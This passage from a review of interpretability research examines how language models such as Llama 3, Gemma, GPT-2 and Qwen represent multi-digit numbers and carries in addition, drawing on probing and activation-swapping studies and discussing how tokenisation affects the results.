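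The table also shows that how the operands are tokenized has a large effect, which Baeumel's group does not discuss. In normal order, both kinds of model solved all the test sums, but the second digit was readable 69% of the time with whole-number operands and 29% with digit operands. For the third digit, the figures were 56% and 13%. Output tokens clearly influence what the model computes before it writes, but input tokens also make a substantial difference.

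One possible reason is that a model that receives each operand as a single token finds the first digit by estimating the entire sum. To determine that 347 + 285 is above 600, it needs a fairly precise estimate, and a probe can recover later digits from that estimate. A model that receives operands as separate digits can add the hundreds and check for a carry without representing 632 as a whole. The probes can't confirm this explanation because they show which digits are readable, not how the model found them.

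### How often papers report the tokeniser

Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers and found that only 11 (9%) stated how their models split numbers into tokens. They searched for titles containing "math", "numer", "number" or "arithmetic", kept the papers that tested language models on numerical problems, and checked every occurrence of "token" in the text.

Three of those 11 compared models with different tokenisers and discussed the consequences. Four deliberately kept to one type of tokeniser, two trained their own models, and two mentioned tokenisers only as background. None treated the tokeniser as changing what the model has to predict.

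Eighty-three papers compared models across the two kinds of tokeniser without noting it. In these papers, a model with a higher score may be better at arithmetic, or it may have learned an easier version of the task. Baeumel's group does not claim that the tokeniser changed the result in any particular paper. The effect could be negligible in some papers and decisive in others, and readers can't tell which without the missing information.

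The search selected papers by title, so it would have missed arithmetic papers with less direct titles. It also covered mainly benchmarks and training methods, so the 9% is a poor guide to interpretability research, where the best-known studies do state their limits on token length.

The survey sorts models into only two groups, those with a separate token for each digit and those with multi-digit tokens. GPT-2 and Llama 3 both belong to the second group, yet 711 is one token in Llama 3 and two in GPT-2. A paper that describes its tokeniser in the survey's terms could therefore leave readers unsure whether each number in its experiments was a single token. For arithmetic, stating the single-token range and how many tokens the operands and answers took would be more useful.

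## Tests on longer numbers and on models that read digit by digit

The 2026 training experiments used models that learned only addition. Pretrained models, by contrast, learn from ordinary text, which often contains long numbers. Most of what researchers know about how they process these numbers comes from probes. Interventions are rarer, and most of those on addition still use single-token numbers.

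### Remainders of numbers up to 999,999

Fu and colleagues extended their linear probes to numbers up to 999,999, most of which take two or three tokens. They trained a probe to read n mod T from the vector at the number's last token in a middle layer. The table gives Cohen's kappa in percent and how many integers from 0 to 999 have their own token in each model. The two Mamba models pass information along in a running state, whereas transformers use attention.

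| Model | Single tokens below 1,000 | mod 10 | mod 100 | mod 1000 | mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 819 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 819 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | −1.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 877 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 2.7 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 999 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,000 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,000 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 | −0.2 |
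| Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 | −0.5 |

Remainders mod 2 and mod 5 were almost perfectly readable too, with a kappa of at least 97.7% in every model. The paper says the result extends to mod 10,000, but its table only goes up to mod 1,000.

Fu and colleagues call this a harder test than the one on single tokens, because the last token alone does not determine the number. That is true, but the last token often determines the remainder. Remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit, which the last token always contains. For mod 100 and mod 1000, it depends on where the tokeniser splits the number. Llama 3 splits from the left:

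| Number | Tokens | Remainders the last token gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847612 | 847, 612 | mod 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1000 | nothing |
| 47612 | 476, 12 | mod 2, 5, 10 and 100 | the 6, for mod 1000 |
| 7612 | 761, 2 | mod 2, 5 and 10 | the 1 for mod 100, and also the 6 for mod 1000 |

Ninety percent of the integers below a million have six digits. If the team drew its numbers evenly from the whole range, a probe using only the last token would score about 91% on mod 1000. The three Llama models scored between 88% and 92%, roughly what one would expect in that case if no information had moved between tokens. With equal shares of four-, five- and six-digit numbers, the same probe would score only about 37%, and 92% would be impressive. The conclusion for Llama therefore depends heavily on how the numbers were sampled.

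GPT-2 gives better evidence. It has no token for 181 of the integers below 1,000, including 711. In a number that ends in 711, the last token will normally hold at most two of those digits, so the 7 must come from an earlier position. GPT-2 also splits off short endings when a longer token is available, as when 2250 becomes 22 and 50. A probe that had only the last token's digits should score well below the 98% and 99% in the table, so GPT-2 has brought earlier digits to the end of the number by the middle layers. It may do this more thoroughly than Llama because its irregular splits make the last token a poor guide, though the probes can't confirm that.

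The remainder after division by 7 depends on every digit. The numbers 847612 and 846612 end in the same token in Llama 3, but the first leaves a remainder of 3 and the second leaves 4. All seven models are at chance on this test, but they are also at or near chance on mod 7 when the number is a single token, so the result can't be attributed to the number's length or a failure to combine tokens. Remainders mod 3 would make a better test because they also depend on every digit, and a probe can read them almost perfectly from Llama 3 8B's single-token embeddings. A probe could read 847612 mod 3 only if the model had combined 847 with 612. The published table has no column for mod 3.

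These results don't show that the models use these remainders to add. The last digit of 847612 is part of the input, and a probe can recover it from the identity of the token 612 without any calculation by the model. A model could also gather the digits of a number for another purpose, such as copying it, and add by a different method. *Addition in Four Movements* notes the same limit for its own probes of multi-digit addition in Llama 3. The probes show what a linear readout can decode, but not whether the model uses that information or follows any carry procedure.

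### Reading every digit at the last position

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva tried to recover every digit of a number, not only a remainder. For each digit, they trained a separate circular probe, with ten evenly spaced positions, on the vector at the last token. The inputs were bare numbers from 1 to 2000, with 1,800 used for training and 200 for validation.

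The probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers 3 and up. Levy and Geva left out the earliest layers because a model needs several layers to put a multi-token number together. Accuracy stayed below about 20% in most bases other than 10, although base 5 did better. A single circle with 2,000 positions, one per number, almost never gave the right value.

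These probes are much stronger evidence of communication between tokens than the remainders are. Mistral reads one digit at a time, so for all but nine of the 2,000 numbers the last token holds only the last digit. When the probe recovers 1, 2 and 2 from the vector at the final 3 of 1223, attention must have brought those digits there. Llama 3 splits every number from 1000 up into two tokens. These numbers are about half the set, so a probe that failed on all of them could not reach 91%. However, base 10 is informative mainly in Llama, because Mistral's input already consists of decimal digits and the model only has to keep them.

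Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the circles. They gave it prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and, in layer 3, reversed the number's vector along the two directions of one digit's circle. This moves the digit to the opposite side of the circle, which adds 5 to the digit and drops any carry. Reversing the tens digit of 375 should therefore make the model answer 325.

The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half the answers were close, for example with the correct digit changed but off by one. Replacing the token with a random number would succeed 0.1% of the time, and an intervention on a linear representation of size succeeded less than 1% of the time, so the circles clearly have some effect. The low exact success rate suggests that Llama has other copies of the digits or passes some of them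 on before layer 3.

The probes cover numbers up to 2000, but this intervention covers only 0 to 999, all single tokens in Llama 3. The team also did not run it on Mistral, which splits nearly every number into multiple tokens.

### Neurons for units, tens and hundreds

*Modular Arithmetic* studied the digits of numbers and then the neurons that add them. It used 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, all with three-digit answers and no carrying or borrowing. Each prompt started with one worked example.

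To find neurons for the units column, the team sorted the prompts by the two units digits. In 347 + 231, these are 7 and 1, so the sum belongs with 157 + 431 and 237 + 361. A neuron that works on this column should respond similarly within such a group and differently between groups. The Fisher score measures this:

F = Σ n(c) · (μ(c) − μ)² / Σ n(c) · σ²(c)

Here c is a pair of digits, n(c) is the number of prompts with that pair, μ(c) and σ²(c) are the mean and variance of the neuron's activity on those prompts, and μ is its mean over all prompts. Neurons above a chosen threshold form the group for that column. The team repeated this for the tens and hundreds.

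They then swapped activity between prompts. For 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of the units group at the last position with its activity on 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the last digit, the model should answer 573. Each test used 200 pairs of problems. The table shows, for additions that differ in the second operand, how much the probability of the intended answer rose and how often the model switched to it.

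| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +31 points, 51% switched | +23 points, 33% | +46 points, 69% |
| Llama 3 70B | +23 points, 24% | +18 points, 15% | +30 points, 34% |
| OLMo 2 7B | +28 points, 44% | +43 points, 54% | +37 points, 52% |

In every case, the intended answer gained more than any other mixture of the two results. General damage to the model would not produce this pattern, so the groups have different roles.

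The separation is far from clean, though. When the team swapped the units group in Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 79 points. The intended answer gained 31, and an answer with both the tens and the units from the other problem gained 11. All the mixtures together gained only 49 points, so the other 30 went to outputs that don't correctly combine digits from the two results. The three groups are also large, covering about 60% of the MLP neurons in the model's relevant layers, so the term "circuit", in the sense of a small sufficient set, fits them only loosely.

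Every operand and answer in these three models is a single token. The paper treats this as an advantage because digit-wise processing cannot then come from the tokeniser. That is reasonable for the paper's question, but using only single-token numbers means the table contains no test of longer ones.

A follow-up in Llama 3 8B tested sums with carries. The team swapped in the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the group also controlled the carry, 578 should become 582. But the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the swap changed the units digit without adding the carry. Swapping the tens group gave the same result for carries into the hundreds. The team concluded that carries probably have a separate mechanism, which it did not look for.

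### One group, two groups or three in Gemma

*Modular Arithmetic* states in its abstract that digit-position circuits exist whether a model encodes longer numbers as one token or digit by digit. In their 2026 paper, Baeumel and colleagues summarise the same work differently, as finding three pathways in models that use whole-number tokens and only one in models that use digit tokens. In both summaries, the claim about digit-by-digit models rests on a single model, Gemma 2 9B, which appears in an appendix.

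Just before Gemma writes the first digit, its hundreds group covers 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons from layer 28 to the end. Its tens group is large only in layers 28 to 31, and there is no units group. The 2026 summary leaves out the tens group, and the abstract of the earlier paper suggests that Gemma is more similar to Llama than the results in the appendix support.

The causal evidence is thin as well. The team swapped only the hundreds group, which raised the probability of the other problem's first digit by about 90 points. The paper itself calls this somewhat trivial, because exchanging most of the neurons is close to exchanging the whole computation. Nobody swapped the tens group, so its suggested role of checking for a carry is a guess, if a sensible one. (The problems had no carries, but the model would still have to check.)

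The larger gap is that the study analyzed only the first digit. After Gemma writes the 5 of 578, it has to produce the 7, and the dominant group of neurons may then be one for the tens. If these are new neurons, Gemma would have three groups, each dominant at a different digit. If they are the same neurons applied to the next column, it would have one general-purpose adder, a very different mechanism from Llama's. Repeating the Fisher analysis at the second and third digits would distinguish these possibilities.

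### Looking ahead for a carry

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, probed for the digits of a three-digit answer while the model was producing the first digit. In Gemma and Mistral, the probes read the first digit accurately, the second less well and the third poorly, with accuracy below 24% in every layer. In Llama 3, which has to produce all three digits at once, the probes could read all three.

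The study infers that the digit-token models look only one column ahead for a carry. With two operands, this fails only when the tens digits add up to 9, as in 347 + 255 = 602. With random digits, that happens one time in ten. Adding more numbers requires looking further ahead more often. The study reports the same limit in Llama 3 when a carry has to come from the next token.

Wen and colleagues found a similar limit in Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers, though they describe it in other terms. They define a carry potential, which adds up everything to the right of the current column:

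Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, Φ is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, so the carry is 1.

Qwen's answers were often off by one when Φ was close to a whole number, but rarely when Φ was about halfway between two. A model that estimates Φ with some noise and then rounds down would produce this pattern. The best fit to the errors had a noise standard deviation of about 0.05 and explained 80% of the variation in the error rate.

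That figure fits a one-column lookahead well. If a model used the exact value of r₁ and an average for everything further right, the calculated standard deviation of its error would also be 0.05, with three random digits in each column. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the noise may come largely from columns the model does not use.

The team also used probes to correct the model's output. One probe read the column total, another estimated Φ, and a rule replaced digits that did not fit the two. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. Using the true carry instead of the estimate of Φ raised accuracy to 96.0%, while using the true column total with a probed carry raised it only to 90.5%. Qwen is evidently better at adding within a column than at passing information from one token to another.

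### Interventions on carries and on multi-token numbers

A literature search through November 2026 found no study that swaps a multi-token operand inside a pretrained model and obtains the predicted sum, and none that traces a carry from the token where it arises to the token it changes. Several studies come close to one or the other.

Wen and colleagues tried to change a carry directly. They took columns whose digits add up to a number ending in 3, where a carry of 1 makes the next output digit 4 and a carry of 2 makes it 5, and pushed Qwen's final-layer vectors from the average for a carry of 1 towards the average for a carry of 2. A large enough push switched the model's output from 4 to 5. Vectors from cases where the model had already made an error needed a smaller push, which the team reads as support for a continuous carry direction.

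The two averages differ in the digit as well as in the carry. In the final layer, a push from "4 with carry 1" towards "5 with carry 2" raises the score of 5 directly, and would do so even if the model did not represent carries. The smaller push needed for errors is just as simple to explain, since the scores of 4 and 5 are probably close in those cases. A cleaner experiment would change the carry in an earlier layer and check whether later layers turn it into the right digit for columns with different totals.

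*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, shows how misleading this overlap can be. Its test of two-digit addition swapped internal values between problems with and without a carry from the units. The carry seemed to appear at the last token in the middle layers, but in those pairs the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did, as it does between 14 + 15 = 29 and 14 + 17 = 31. The intervention failed completely on random pairs, in which the carry and that digit were independent, so the apparent carry was probably just the tens digit of the answer.

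*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports further negative results. It tests two interventions, one using a learned set of directions for the carry and one copying short stretches of the residual stream from one run to another. Neither supported a simple causal account of how the model computes carries. The study warns that such a result does not prove the information is absent. The same caution applies to the benchmark's failure, since an intervention can miss a carry that the model stores elsewhere or in several places.

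The best causal result for numbers that span several tokens comes from a task in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two numbers. Hindupur and colleagues changed a number's value along one direction at its last digit. This had the predicted effect on the answer in 94% of unseen cases with two-digit numbers. With three-digit numbers, two separate fits reached 86% and 80%. A single position can therefore hold a usable estimate of the size of a three-token number.

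This doesn't mean that the position represents the whole number. In another test, the team replaced the entire layer-13 vector at the last digit of the second number. Given 55 and 33, with the vector taken from a prompt with 55 and 70, Qwen answered 30. The replacement vector contained enough information about the size of 70 to make the model choose the second number, but the model's answer combined the 3 from the untouched first digit with the 0 from the replaced position. Given 71 and 52, with the vector taken from 89, it answered 59.

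Such mixed answers would make it much harder to repeat the helix experiment on digit tokens. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark could replace 15 by replacing one vector. In Qwen, replacing the vector at one position nearly halfway through the model's 28 layers can change a number's size for one purpose and only its last digit for another. A researcher who wanted to swap an operand in a sum would first have to find out which positions the addition uses, and whether it uses the number's size, its separate digits or both.
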